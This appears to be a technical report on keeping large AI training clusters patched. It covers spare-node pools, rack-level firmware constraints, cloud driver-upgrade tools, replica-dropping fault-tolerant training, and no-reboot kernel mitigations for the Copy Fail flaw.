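A spare node can sit idle, reserved for the run, or do other work until the run needs it. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, separates these spares into two pools. In the first, a job that needs 4,096 servers might receive 4,112, so that 16 are ready to take over immediately. Servers in the second pool run other jobs, which wastes less capacity but adds a delay while the operator stops those jobs and prepares the machines.

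That delay is a problem after a crash but hardly matters for a planned patch, because the operator can prepare the servers in advance. Borrowing nodes from other work for a few hours could therefore cost much less than the model's permanent reserve. Meta had plenty of room to do this with Llama 3, since it ran the 16,000-GPU job inside a cluster of 24,000, according to Lao and colleagues. They also report that Google keeps standby blocks of TPUs, its own AI chips, in each of its large pods for rolling maintenance and recovery.

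Using failure spares for patching is risky because if all 16 spare servers in the example are being updated when a node fails, the run has to wait. Wan and colleagues write that when a failure at ByteDance takes out more nodes than the standby pool holds, the system orders replacements and resumes training only after all of them have finished setting up. Keeping separate reserves for maintenance and failures, as Meta does, avoids most of this risk.

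The location of the spares matters too, particularly in rack-scale systems. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) compares designs for a Meta cluster with 1,024 racks of 72 GPUs. Spares can be trays inside each rack or whole racks elsewhere in the building. The best design with only whole-rack spares keeps 8.6% of capacity in reserve. A design that reserves 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack sets aside 11.1%, plus another 1.4% in whole racks, but it produces about 2% more useful work because the GPUs in use can draw the power that the idle ones don't need.

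Quirk and colleagues planned these reserves for hardware failures, but the spare GPUs would also make some patches easier. Eight GPUs occupy 4 of the 36 trays in one of these racks. For an update that affects only single trays, such as a new driver, the operator could patch four trays in every rack at once and cover the whole cluster in nine rounds. The spares would have to be idle, and every rack would have to be ready before each swap.

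Some capacity is available because the job can't use it. Depending on how a model is divided among GPUs, the number of working racks in a building may have to be a multiple of some group size. If the group size is 16 and a building has 256 racks, holding back one spare leaves 255. The job can use only 240 of those, so 15 are stranded. Quirk and colleagues count stranded racks as waste, though they note that other work could use them. A rolling update could also use them.

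### When the smallest batch is a rack

Operators of eight-GPU servers can update almost any number of them at a time. In rack-scale systems, many updates must cover at least a whole rack, because NVIDIA requires all the compute and NVLink shelves in a rack to move to new firmware together.

Cloud customers face a similar minimum and can't ask for maintenance on one machine at a time. Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X* defines a "sub-block", the basic unit of capacity on one of these systems, as 18 machines with 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain. Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations* describes separate alerts for when maintenance on a sub-block is scheduled, starts and finishes.

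This minimum isn't a serious constraint for a large run. The 2,000-node example has 16,000 GPUs, or about 222 racks of 72. With the same pause and period as before, the best batch is 3.4 racks. The minimum starts to matter below about 66 racks, or 4,700 GPUs, where one rack is larger than the best batch. It also matters more if the pauses are much shorter, because short pauses favour small batches.

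A larger unit is also more likely to contain something broken. Quirk and colleagues assume that a tray fails once in 20,000 hours on average and takes 24 hours to repair, so each tray is out of service 0.12% of the time. In a rack of 36 trays, the chance that at least one is in repair is about 4%. An operator that updated only fully healthy racks would therefore miss about 4% of racks on each pass, much as Meta's trains missed sleds that contained a faulty server.

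Updating several trays at once can shorten the time a rack is out of service. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* explains how to do this with the company's firmware tool. However, the management controller doesn't have enough memory for its own update and the compute tray's at the same time.

### Limits in cloud and vendor tools

Google offers customers two procedures for maintaining the physical machines that run Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its managed version of Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* recommends choosing between them based on whether the nodes train models or answer users' requests.

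For training, Google recommends a "parallel" strategy, in which the customer saves a checkpoint, stops the job, and starts maintenance on all the nodes at once. The customer can also upgrade the nodes' Kubernetes software, and restarts the job when everything has finished. Google warns that this takes several hours.

For inference, in which finished models answer requests, it recommends a "rolling" strategy. Separate copies of the model run on different nodes, so a service can lose a few copies and keep answering. The customer chooses a batch small enough to keep the service running but large enough to meet the maintenance deadline. Google's formula allows four hours per batch:

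1. Divide the hours left before the deadline by four and round down, which gives the number of batches that fit.
2. Divide the number of nodes by that number, which gives the smallest batch that will finish in time.

A rolling update that takes four hours per batch can get through 180 batches in 30 days, so updating 2,000 nodes in that time requires batches of at least 12. In three days it can get through only 18 batches, so each needs at least 112 nodes. A lab that wanted to patch all 2,000 nodes in three days during a training run would need 112 spare nodes, even if pausing the run lost no training time.

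The earlier model helps explain why Google recommends a full stop for training. A rolling cycle with batches of 30 loses about 44,000 node-hours. Stopping all 2,000 nodes for four hours, plus ten minutes to restart, loses about 8,300. The full stop loses less time unless it lasts nearly 22 hours. Its main disadvantage is that a faulty update would reach every node before anyone had seen it running in production.

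GPU makers' driver tools also limit how many nodes can be unavailable at once. By default, NVIDIA's tool upgrades one node at a time and starts no new upgrades once 25% of the nodes are unavailable. Nodes that operators have cordoned for other reasons count toward the 25%, so an upgrade may make no progress on a cluster with many nodes in repair. Operators can change both limits, pause the whole upgrade or skip individual nodes.

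AMD's *Driver Upgrade Guide* describes a similar tool with the same two defaults. The tool also reboots each node after the upgrade, unless the operator turns this off, and waits up to 60 minutes for it to come back. An upgrade times out after two hours. Nodes whose upgrade failed count toward the 25% limit, so the limit works as a crude automatic stop. On 2,000 nodes, a driver that failed everywhere would break as many as 500 of them before the tool stopped.

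These defaults suit clusters with many small jobs. In a single synchronous run, upgrading one node at a time would cause 2,000 pauses and nearly 14 days of lost training, while taking 25% of the nodes offline at once would require 500 spares. A lab would have to set both limits to match its number of spare nodes, and mark the nodes still in the run so that the tool skipped them.

### Why a routine release takes weeks

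The time spent on each node accounts for only a small part of how long a normal release takes. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes the release process for a fleet of custom AI accelerators spread over tens of thousands of machines. Vashishtha is a release engineer for the fleet, but it isn't clear which company runs it.

His team usually changes most of the software under a training job in a single release, including accelerator firmware, management-controller firmware, network-card software and drivers. Each release first runs for a few days on dedicated test fleets, which put it through memory tests, long training benchmarks and heavy communication between chips. The team tests this much before production because many faults appear only when hundreds of chips exchange data at full load, or after hours of continuous work, and a small group of production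 machines could run the new version without triggering them.

The engineers test rollback, the return to the previous version, as thoroughly as the upgrade. Over four days, they move the test machines to the new release and back 20 times. They don't approve the release until both the upgrade and the rollback work without errors. Rollback needs this much testing because some updates change a device in ways that are hard to undo, and rolling back a single component can leave it incompatible with newer software elsewhere on the machine.

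The release then goes to production over two weeks, one region at a time. Two zones in the same region never update on the same day, and the largest zones go last. The schedule also has to avoid holiday freezes and other releases still in progress.

In one case, the automation froze a firmware rollout after six days because too many machines in one zone had failed to reboot cleanly. Vashishtha's team found that a known hardware fault had left these machines stuck for hours before the update reached them. The engineers changed the check to ignore machines that were already unhealthy, and the rollout finished nine days later. It took about 15 days in total, close to the usual two weeks, so the false alarm caused little delay. In a security emergency, even a few hours of investigation at 1 a.m. would be more serious.

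The test fleets also caught a problem that affected only speed. New firmware lowered the power limit of each accelerator to keep a full rack within its power budget. The firmware passed every component test but made the steps of a standard training benchmark 5% slower. The firmware team had expected the slowdown and accepted it without telling the people responsible for performance. The company shipped the previous version instead and lost three days.

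Another fault came from a program that collects information about each accelerator card. It stored the data in a fixed amount of memory and never cleared it between cards. This did no harm until a new version made each card's data about three times larger, which overflowed the memory on the largest machines.

### Weighing caution against exposure

The 5% slowdown from a bad update would add three days to a 60-day run, as much time as 432 ten-minute pauses. A fault that corrupted results or left nodes unable to boot could be worse. Operators therefore have good reason to test a release before it reaches a large run and to be able to roll it back.

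Testing doesn't justify all of the delay in a staged rollout. Vashishtha's schedule takes roughly three weeks from the start of testing to the last machine. At Meta, Gupta and colleagues report two weeks of qualification for one urgent firmware fix, followed by about six weeks of rollout that ran into two scheduled deployment freezes. Testing can find faults, but holding a finished fix until a freeze ends or the next scheduled release only leaves nodes exposed for longer.

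If the attacker who breached NHN Cloud used one of the driver flaws that NVIDIA had fixed 60 days earlier, a three-week release would have finished before the breach. A rollout at the pace of Meta's trains for network cards would still have left up to 10% of the servers open to attack.

Large training clusters may wait longer than average for updates because they are likely to be in the largest zones, which Vashishtha's team updates last, and could lose the most from an interruption. Google Cloud's *Manage AI-optimized GKE clusters* recommends that customers with AI workloads use the "no minor or node upgrades" exclusion. This protects long jobs from unexpected restarts, but customers must then schedule the postponed updates themselves.

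A lab could shorten the process and keep most of the protection by releasing security fixes separately. Adding a fix for one component to versions already in use creates fewer new combinations to test than a release that changes nearly everything. A lab that rolled back a combined release because of a slowdown would lose the security fix too, restoring the flaw it corrected.

A lab with a single cluster also gains little from a schedule meant to keep many regions from failing together. It could test the fix on a separate group of nodes, patch its spares, let a first batch run in production for a few hours, and then patch the rest faster. In those hours it would catch machines that run slowly or fail to restart, but not faults that appear only after days of load.

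Operators can sometimes remove the danger before the rollout finishes. Meta's urgent firmware fix corrected a flaw that made network cards write data to the wrong place in a server's memory. Gupta and colleagues expected the fix to take four to six weeks to reach the fleet after qualification, which they considered too long, so they had the servers stop using the affected page of memory. This made the stray writes harmless, and the servers kept working while the firmware went through its normal tests and rollout.

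## Can a run keep training while some of its machines are away?

A run can keep training without some of its machines if its software can drop a whole replica and add it back later. Replicas hold identical weights, so the run loses speed but no information as long as one complete replica remains. Google used a similar approach to train Gemini 2.5, and Meta has tested its own version on about 98,000 GPUs. Both companies built their systems to handle hardware failures, but the same mechanism could let an operator patch a cluster one replica at a time, although neither company describes doing that.

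### Dropping a replica

Meta's method is Fault Tolerant HSDP (hybrid sharded data parallelism). Salpekar and colleagues keep each replica within one building because its GPUs exchange data constantly. Replicas share only their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, and this exchange is less affected by the longer delays between buildings.

GPUs in the same position in different replicas hold the same piece of the model, so each GPU exchanges gradients only with its counterparts. NCCL fixes the list of participants when the job starts, so losing one means rebuilding connections across the whole job. Meta wrote a replacement in which the servers' CPUs manage the list and the GPUs only move the data. The CPUs can remove or add a replica while the other replicas keep their training state in memory. In benchmarks with up to 16 participants, the replacement was at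 most 7% slower than NCCL and sometimes slightly faster.

When a GPU fails, the system responds as follows:

1. The other replicas wait 60 seconds, the length of about three training steps, before treating the replica as lost.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs finished exchanging gradients. If they did, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
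3. The surviving replicas continue training, with less data in each step.
4. The failed replica receives a replacement node, restarts all its GPUs and does most of its setup separately.
5. It copies the current training state from a healthy replica and rejoins.

The last step is difficult because the weights keep changing. A replica that spent a minute copying them would already be out of date when it finished. Meta avoids this by using the time within a single training step. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state as they stood at the end of step 99, and these don't change until the end of step 100. The healthy replicas then contribute their gradients, while the returning replica contributes zeros. With 11 healthy replicas and one returning, every replica calculates:

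new weights = update(weights after step 99, g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0)

Here g₁ to g₁₁ are the gradients from the healthy replicas. The zero does not change the sum, so all 12 replicas apply the same update to the same weights and finish step 100 with identical copies. The returning replica trains normally from step 101.

Returning GPUs have to copy the healthy GPUs' state within one training step, which takes about 20 seconds. The healthy GPUs place their state in server memory, and the returning GPUs download it over a connection separate from the training traffic. If the copy runs late, the other GPUs wait up to a set limit.

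Smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost to each failure, but every replica must hold the whole model, so a small one can run out of GPU memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the optimizer state into server memory to free GPU memory.

### What Meta measured on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues trained a model with several trillion parameters on 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, spread across four buildings, and deliberately killed one replica. Each remaining GPU ran as fast as it had before, which was also as fast as in training without the method.

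Killing the replica stalled the whole run for about three minutes, roughly twice as long as the team had expected. The team traced 45 seconds of the stall to a system that smooths changes in power use and another 45 to a software bug. It had a solution for the first problem and had fixed the bug, but had not repeated the test. When the replica rejoined, the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

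The measured total was therefore closer to five minutes than to the three that Meta reports. It would fall to roughly three minutes if both fixes work as expected. An ordinary restart on this many GPUs takes up to ten minutes.

Meta's other main result, a rise in effective training time from 44% to 80%, comes from a calculation. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes. With Fault Tolerant HSDP, the run spends 8 of those minutes at full strength, 3 stalled and 7 with 11 of its 12 replicas:

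(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

With the stalls that Meta measured, the result is about 72%. The result also depends on the assumed failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes instead, the method would raise effective training time from 80% to 93%.

### Does the model suffer?

Each step uses less data while a replica is away, which could affect the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs by training mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They removed up to three replicas at once for as long as 4,000 steps. In the harshest setting, they did this twice every 11,000 steps.

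Progress fluctuated more when replicas were missing, especially when three were. By the end, the team couldn't tell the models trained with missing replicas from those trained without interruption, either by training error or by results on unseen code, mathematics, reasoning and general text.

The absences in the test were probably long enough for patching. At 20 seconds a step, 4,000 steps would take about 22 hours, much longer than the few hours a patch might need. The test also suggests that removing and returning replicas does not in itself spoil training.

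These comparisons can't establish that a model with trillions of parameters would behave the same way on nearly 400 times as many GPUs. A lasting loss of quality could also be too small to see in them. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale, but point out that labs routinely choose training settings on small models because they can't afford to repeat the largest runs. Their test on 98,000 GPUs was too short to measure a model's final quality.

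### Google's production run and other methods

The strongest evidence from production is in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes a run on several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. Hardware failed several times an hour. When it failed in one "slice" of a pod, the run continued without that slice. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the old method, and throughput stayed at about 97% while the slice recovered.

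The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run. Reconfiguration took about half of the remaining time, and rare cases in which the mechanism failed took the other half. An operator patching with such a system would have to allow for an occasional long stop as well as many short ones.

Google also used standby blocks for rolling maintenance in an earlier run. *Gemini* (2023) reports that each pod of 4,096 TPUs had a few standby blocks of 64 TPUs each, and that optical switches could rewire a pod in about ten seconds to include or exclude a block. This is close to patching during a run, although the report doesn't list the steps or say what kind of maintenance took place.

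Newer hardware keeps this arrangement. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe a pod of 9,216 TPUs that can run four jobs of 2,048 TPUs each with 16 blocks spare. They say the main threat to availability is the ordinary servers that control the TPUs. Those servers run operating systems, so they need kernel patches too.

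In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) divide a cluster into "learners" that each train a copy of the model at their own pace. At every step, a central program collects one of the model's 24 portions from the available learners, without waiting for any that are missing, then combines their versions and sends back the result. The copies differ slightly between exchanges, which ordinary synchronous training doesn't allow.

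In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight learners kept 88% of the cluster's capacity productive, compared with 58% for a method that drops slices as Google's production system does. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, roughly ten times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so the advantage would be smaller on hardware as reliable as Meta's. The study's real training used about 1,000 chips and models of up to nine billion parameters. Most scores were close to those from ordinary training. After further training, the decoupled models scored lower on a knowledge test (about 18% against 21%) but higher on mathematics.

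Two smaller research systems deal with the loss of single nodes. In *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025), a neighbouring node does the missing node's work as well as its own. To keep up, it skips part of the calculation in the model's attention layers and approximates some gradients elsewhere. Throughput fell by only 4.18% in a test with frequent failures on a seven-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues' FFTrainer instead shortens the stop by keeping a backup of each node's state on a neighbour. It cut recovery on 128 GPUs from about 1,000 seconds to 29, but the run still halts and needs a replacement node.

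| Method | What can be missing | Cost while it is missing | Largest real use described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Tolerant HSDP | Whole replicas | Their share of throughput, plus minutes of stalling | One short test on 98,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Google's slice system | Slices of a TPU pod | About 3% of throughput, plus tens of seconds | Production run on several pods | *Gemini 2.5* |
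| Decoupled DiLoCo | Whole learners | Their share of throughput | Experiments on about 1,000 chips | Douillard and colleagues |
| MeCeFO | Single nodes | Approximate gradients and slightly lower throughput | Research experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model | Hu and colleagues |
| FFTrainer | Nothing, because the run needs a replacement | A stop of about 29 seconds | Experiment on 128 GPUs | Zhao and colleagues |

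Labs without their own system can use some public tools. PyTorch has open-source software that lets healthy replicas continue, which it has demonstrated on four groups of eight AMD GPUs. AWS sells a service that shrinks a training job when more important work needs the machines. According to AWS's *Using elastic training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the service saves a checkpoint and resumes at the new size, so the job pauses. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes software that continues a job with fewer TPUs after a failure, but when Google plans to withdraw its interruptible "Spot" machines, a separate feature suspends the job. A tool that keeps a job running after a failure therefore may not do the same during planned maintenance.

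### Patching one replica at a time

Salpekar and colleagues don't discuss using Fault Tolerant HSDP for maintenance. The following procedure is an inference from how it handles failures, applied to their cluster of 12 replicas with 1,024 nodes each:

1. The operator saves a fresh checkpoint to shared storage as a precaution.
2. At the end of a training step, one replica leaves the gradient exchange.
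3. The other 11 continue at about 92% of full throughput while the operator patches and reboots all the nodes in the missing replica.
4. The patched nodes pass their health checks, start the training software and rebuild the connections within their replica.
5. The replica copies the current state, contributes zeros for one step and resumes training.
6. The operator compares its speed and results with those of the other replicas, then moves on to the next one.

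A planned departure should cause less delay than a failure. The other replicas wouldn't have to wait for a timeout or repeat a step, so they would lose only the few seconds needed to rebuild the gradient exchange. Each replica's return would probably still cause a delay of about 100 seconds, or 20 minutes in total for 12 replicas.

Patching one replica at a time doesn't reduce the computing time lost while nodes are being patched. If each of M replicas takes time P to patch, the run loses 1/M of its throughput for a total time of M × P. That equals P of full-speed training, the same loss as if the operator patched every node at once. Patching also takes longer from start to finish, because the last replica has to wait for all the others.

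The benefits are that the run never has to restart from nothing, a faulty update reaches one replica before the rest, and the operator needs no large reserve of spare nodes. If patching takes much longer than expected, the other 11 replicas keep working.

If the full cluster has a failure every 50 minutes, about four ordinary failures would hit the remaining replicas during a four-hour patch. Each would remove a second replica for about ten minutes. The accuracy test included worse conditions, but the large test involved only one missing replica.

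### Different drivers in one run

For most of the rollout, patched replicas would exchange gradients with unpatched ones. Meta already allows different firmware and operating systems within a job. Patching a whole replica together makes the mixture easier to manage, because nodes with different versions then interact only when replicas exchange gradients. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of TPU in one run, a much larger difference than a driver version, and matched the quality of fully synchronized learners. However, they used a two-billion-parameter model and their looser form of synchronization.

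Fault Tolerant HSDP requires its replicas to agree more exactly than decoupled learners must. Each replica updates its own weights, so a new driver that slightly changed the arithmetic could make the copies drift apart. Decoupled learners regularly receive common weights, which limits such drift. Before the rollout, an operator could check for drift with a technique Meta uses to find faulty hardware, in which servers repeat identical training steps and engineers compare the resulting checkpoints.

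A fix that needs a new CUDA version would probably still require a full restart, because the software inside the job has to match. Until the operator has patched every replica, an attacker who controlled an unpatched one might be able to tamper with the gradients that patched replicas apply.

### Shared switches and storage

An operator can update the switch in a rack while the rack's replica is away. Switches higher in the network serve several replicas, so they need a different solution.

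OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies have developed a network that lets a run keep training while switches reboot. Araujo, Chow and colleagues describe it in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. Its network cards spread each transfer over many paths and quickly stop using any path that loses data. Operators rebooted upper-level switches four times during a run on 75,000 GPUs. In the case the paper examines, throughput dipped when the switch first malfunctioned but not when it rebooted. Operators don't need to coordinate these reboots with the training job.

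Switches connected directly to nodes need more care. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, a fault on one of these switches repeatedly cut four links and reduced the whole job's throughput by about 25% for a minute. Updating these switches while their replica is away would avoid such a slowdown, if no other replica uses them.

Shared storage and the service that tracks healthy replicas have to stay available throughout, so they need separate rolling updates. Withdrawing a replica adds limited load to storage, because returning GPUs copy their weights from other GPUs and any remaining replica can write checkpoints.

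### Smaller batches

With 11 of 12 replicas, each step processes 8.3% less data and produces a slightly noisier estimate of how the weights should change. One response is to reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. Salpekar and colleagues recommend multiplying it by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With one missing, multiplying by √(11/12) lowers the learning rate by about 4%. This adjustment smoothed the fluctuations in their small test, although the models recovered without it.

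AWS's service instead keeps the amount of data in each step constant as it adds or removes replicas, and adjusts the learning rate. With 11 replicas doing the work of 12, each step would take about 9% longer.

In Meta's system, a returning replica also resumes its own training data where it left off. A replica that missed far more steps than the others would still have data left when they finished. Patching every replica once, for about the same length of time, would largely avoid this.

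The number of replicas sets a firmer limit. Withdrawing one of 12 replicas reduces throughput by about 8%, while withdrawing one of four reduces it by 25%. A run with a single replica has to stop when that replica is withdrawn.

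## Which flaws can be closed without a reboot?

An operator can close some kernel flaws on a running node within hours, without stopping the training job. The three main ways are to unload the faulty part of the kernel, block programs from reaching it, or redirect calls from the faulty code to a corrected version. The first two are mitigations, which prevent anyone from using a flaw but don't install the corrected code. All three are much less useful for GPU drivers, and none can change firmware.

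Operators used all three in 2026 against Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 April. It let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine, and let an attacker inside a container take over the host. The flaw was in algif_aead, which lets programs ask the kernel to perform certain kinds of encryption. Few servers need that component, so Copy Fail was easier to close without a reboot than many kernel flaws.

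### Unloading the module

Linux can keep optional features in modules, separate files that the kernel loads when needed. Unloading a module removes its code, and any flaw in it, from the running kernel.

Together AI's *From 732 bytes to nowhere* (2026) describes how the company, which rents out GPUs, did this across its fleet within hours. None of its training or inference servers depended on algif_aead. Engineers unloaded the module, then moved its file out of the standard directory so that nothing could load it again, even after a reboot into the same vulnerable kernel. They also added a check to their configuration management software so that a server counts as healthy only after both steps are complete. The company published its account the day after the disclosure but doesn't say how many servers it changed.

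Unloading a module breaks any program that relies on it. In *Re: CVE-2026-31431*, a message to a security mailing list, Rainbolt (2026) reported that Linux software for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and disk encryption contains code that uses the interface. He hadn't managed to make any of these programs fail, and thought the step might be safe enough for most people. Training nodes rarely need Bluetooth, but some encrypt their disks, so an operator should test the change on a few nodes first.

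### When the code is built in

A kernel feature can be compiled as a module or as part of the kernel itself. Red Hat builds algif_aead into its kernel, so there is no module to unload. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) instead gives boot arguments, which are settings the kernel reads as it starts. One makes the kernel skip the function that sets up algif_aead. That function runs only during startup, so the setting has no effect until the machine reboots.

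OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, therefore gave its members two sets of instructions. Systems based on Debian could unload the module, while those based on Red Hat needed the boot argument and a reboot. A training cluster that followed the Red Hat instructions had to stop for that reboot, then reboot again to run the fix after Red Hat released its first corrected kernel on 4 May.

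Using the wrong instructions could leave a node exposed without anyone noticing. University of Tartu's *CVE-2026-31431* warns that the module method fails silently where the code is built into the kernel. The command that the flaw's discoverers recommended discards error messages and reports success whether or not it works. Hyperstack's *Security advisory* (2026), from another GPU cloud company, told customers to unload the module on every Linux virtual machine. It didn't mention that this fails where the code is built in, although it listed Red Hat's system among those with patches available. A safer procedure ends by running a harmless program on every node that requests the blocked interface, to confirm that the kernel rejects the request.

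### Blocking the request

Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities, couldn't unload the module because some of its software needed the kernel's encryption interface. *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, by Arges, Zaman and Islam, explains that the company discovered this when it tried unloading the module in a test data centre on the first evening. Engineers reversed the change before it reached production.

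They then wrote a policy using BPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Whenever a program tried to open the encryption interface, the policy checked the program's file path against a list of approved programs and refused access if it wasn't listed. Requests for other kinds of connection went through as before.

A mistake in the list could have caused an outage, so the engineers first recorded which programs used the interface. Within hours they had data from hundreds of thousands of servers, and the only legitimate program using it was an internal service they already knew about. They turned on the policy across the fleet without rebooting any servers on the evening of 30 April, a little over a day after the disclosure.

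A policy like this stops the request before it reaches the flawed code, so it should work whether that code is in a module or built in. It could have avoided the extra reboot on a cluster running Red Hat's kernel. But the kernel must already have support for such policies enabled, and enabling it can itself require a reboot. OSG also suggested filters that restrict which system calls a container can make. A container normally gets its filter when it starts, so adding one to a training job means restarting the job, though not the node.

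Blocking leaves the flawed code in place, so an attacker who takes over an approved program can still reach it. Operators also can't block a flaw in something every program needs, such as reading files. Nor does a block do anything about an attack that has already succeeded. Cloudflare searched its logs back to 48 hours before the disclosure for signs of earlier use of the flaw and found none. OSG advised rebooting any machine on which staff suspected an attack, because the attack's effects could remain in memory.

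In May, a kernel maintainer proposed a more general tool in Levin's *[PATCH] killswitch* (2026). An administrator would name one kernel function, and every later call to it would return an error without running the function's code. The change would take effect at once and last until the next reboot. Administrators wouldn't have to write a policy for each flaw, but programs that need the function would lose access to it. TechRadar's *Experts propose Linux kernel "killswitch" following worrying recent security issues* reported that the proposal was still under review and that the tool could make systems unstable.

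### Live patching

Live patching corrects the flawed code and keeps the feature working. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* sets out the process, which is roughly as follows:

1. A vendor writes corrected versions of the faulty functions and packages them as a module.
2. The operator loads the module, and the kernel places a redirection at the start of each faulty function.
3. The kernel moves each running task to the new code when it is safe. For a sleeping task, this means checking that the task isn't partway through a faulty function. Other tasks switch when they next leave the kernel.
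4. When every task has switched, the patch is complete.

This usually takes a few seconds. A task that is asleep inside a faulty function can delay the switch indefinitely, although the kernel tries to wake such tasks every 15 seconds. An administrator can force the switch, but this can harm the system, and the documentation advises planning a reboot afterwards. A training process would rarely be inside the encryption code that Copy Fail affected, so it probably wouldn't delay that patch.

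Live patching works best for small, self-contained fixes, such as adding a missing check on the size of data. A fix that changes how several functions share data is harder, because the functions must all switch together at a moment when nothing is using the old data. Live patching can't change functions that the kernel's tracing system can't intercept, including parts of the tracing system itself.

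Live patches for Copy Fail took longer to arrive than the mitigations. Yourwebhoster's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) records that KernelCare, a commercial service, had patches for most major Linux distributions by 2 May, three days after the disclosure. Each patch must also match the node's kernel. Ubuntu lists live patches for its general-purpose kernels and those it builds for the large cloud companies, but not for linux-nvidia, its variant for NVIDIA systems. A GPU cluster running that variant would have needed another method.

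Live patching can help where the vulnerable code is built into the kernel. In *Solution*, wangzheng422 (2026) tested this on nodes running Red Hat's operating system for container clusters. A live patch closed Copy Fail without a reboot, and the engineer confirmed the result by comparing patched and unpatched nodes. However, the patch came from a package for a slightly newer kernel than the one on the nodes. One successful test is weak evidence that a mismatched patch will work on thousands of machines, so an operator should get a patch that the vendor supports for the exact kernel its nodes run.

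A live-patched node still reports its old kernel version, so an inventory tool that reads only the version number will list it as vulnerable. The operator has to check the live patch's status separately.

### GPU drivers and firmware

A job has to stop for a GPU driver update because the driver tracks the job's GPU memory and queued work. Training needs the driver constantly, so a policy can't block all access to it, but it could block every other program on the node from using the GPU. That would make some driver flaws harder to reach, though it wouldn't help if the attacker had already taken over the training program.

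Live patching might work for some driver flaws, since it can redirect functions in modules as well as in the core kernel, but someone would have to write and test a patch for each driver version in use. A kernel live patch can't change the parts of the driver software that run in libraries inside the job or as firmware on the GPU.

Most firmware updates need a reset or power cycle, but occasionally the operating system can work around the flaw instead, as it did with faulty network cards in Meta's servers. That worked because the damage was confined to a known page of memory.

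### Saving the state of a GPU

Another approach is to save a running program, release the GPU for maintenance and restore the program afterwards. NVIDIA published a tool for this, cuda-checkpoint, in 2024. It waits for the GPU to finish the work already submitted, copies the contents of GPU memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU, an open-source tool that saves ordinary Linux programs to disk, can then save the rest of the program.

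These tools are poorly suited to large training runs. The first version of cuda-checkpoint couldn't handle memory shared between processes, which training software uses to move data between GPUs in a node. The job would also have to rebuild its network connections to thousands of other nodes.

Driver updates are also a problem because a restored program still contains the old driver libraries, which normally have to match the driver's kernel modules. Saving GPU state is therefore more promising for a kernel update that leaves the driver version unchanged. Even then, a training run already has its own checkpoints, so it could gain at most a faster restart.

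### Replacing the kernel beneath a virtual machine

Cloud companies often rent out GPU nodes as virtual machines, each running its own kernel on top of the host's. To update a host, they usually move its virtual machines to other hosts without stopping them. KVM Forum's *Preserving VFIO PCI Devices During Kernel Live Updates* (2025), a summary of a talk by a Google engineer, states that this isn't feasible for virtual machines that rely on GPUs or for large training clusters.

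Google is working on a different method, live update, in which the virtual machines stay on the same host. The host pauses them, leaves their memory in place and starts a new kernel without repeating the firmware's startup checks. The new kernel takes over the memory and devices and resumes the virtual machines. According to *Supporting Live Update in VFIO* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), the only effect on software inside the virtual machines should be a short pause.

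Linux already has the parts that preserve memory. Version 6.16 added the mechanism for passing memory from one kernel to the next, and version 6.19 added the software that coordinates an update. Phoronix's *Live Update Orchestrator "LUO" Merged For Linux 6.19* reports that Google uses that software in production.

Preserving a working GPU is much further off. Sharma (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/20] vfio/pci*, lists five phases for devices attached to virtual machines:

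1. The virtual machine keeps its claim on the device, but the host resets the device.
2. The device goes through the update without a reset.
3. The device also continues to read and write memory during the update.
4. It does so with the host's usual hardware controls on which memory it can reach.
5. The same works for a device that the host has divided into several virtual ones.

The code Sharma posted in July covers only the first phase. A reset would wipe a GPU's training state, so the job would have to restart from a checkpoint. Sharma tested the code on an Intel data-transfer device rather than a GPU. According to Duan (2026), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from July 27, 2026*, developers were still revising this code and the two sets of changes that go with it. In the summary of an October talk, *VFIO Live Update Road to Continuous DMA*, Sharma (2026) still describes uninterrupted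 memory access as future work.

Matlack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/12] PCI*, also leaves direct transfers between devices for later. Large training runs rely on these transfers to move data from GPUs to network cards. Google may have a more advanced internal version, but the work it has made public can't yet update a host while a training job is running on it.

If the later phases succeed, a cloud company could update all of a run's host kernels by pausing the hosts together for a few seconds, far less than the ten minutes that NCCL waits by default. The kernel inside each virtual machine, where the GPU driver and the training job run, would still need its own fix. A lab that runs jobs directly on its servers would gain nothing.

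### Do temporary fixes become permanent?

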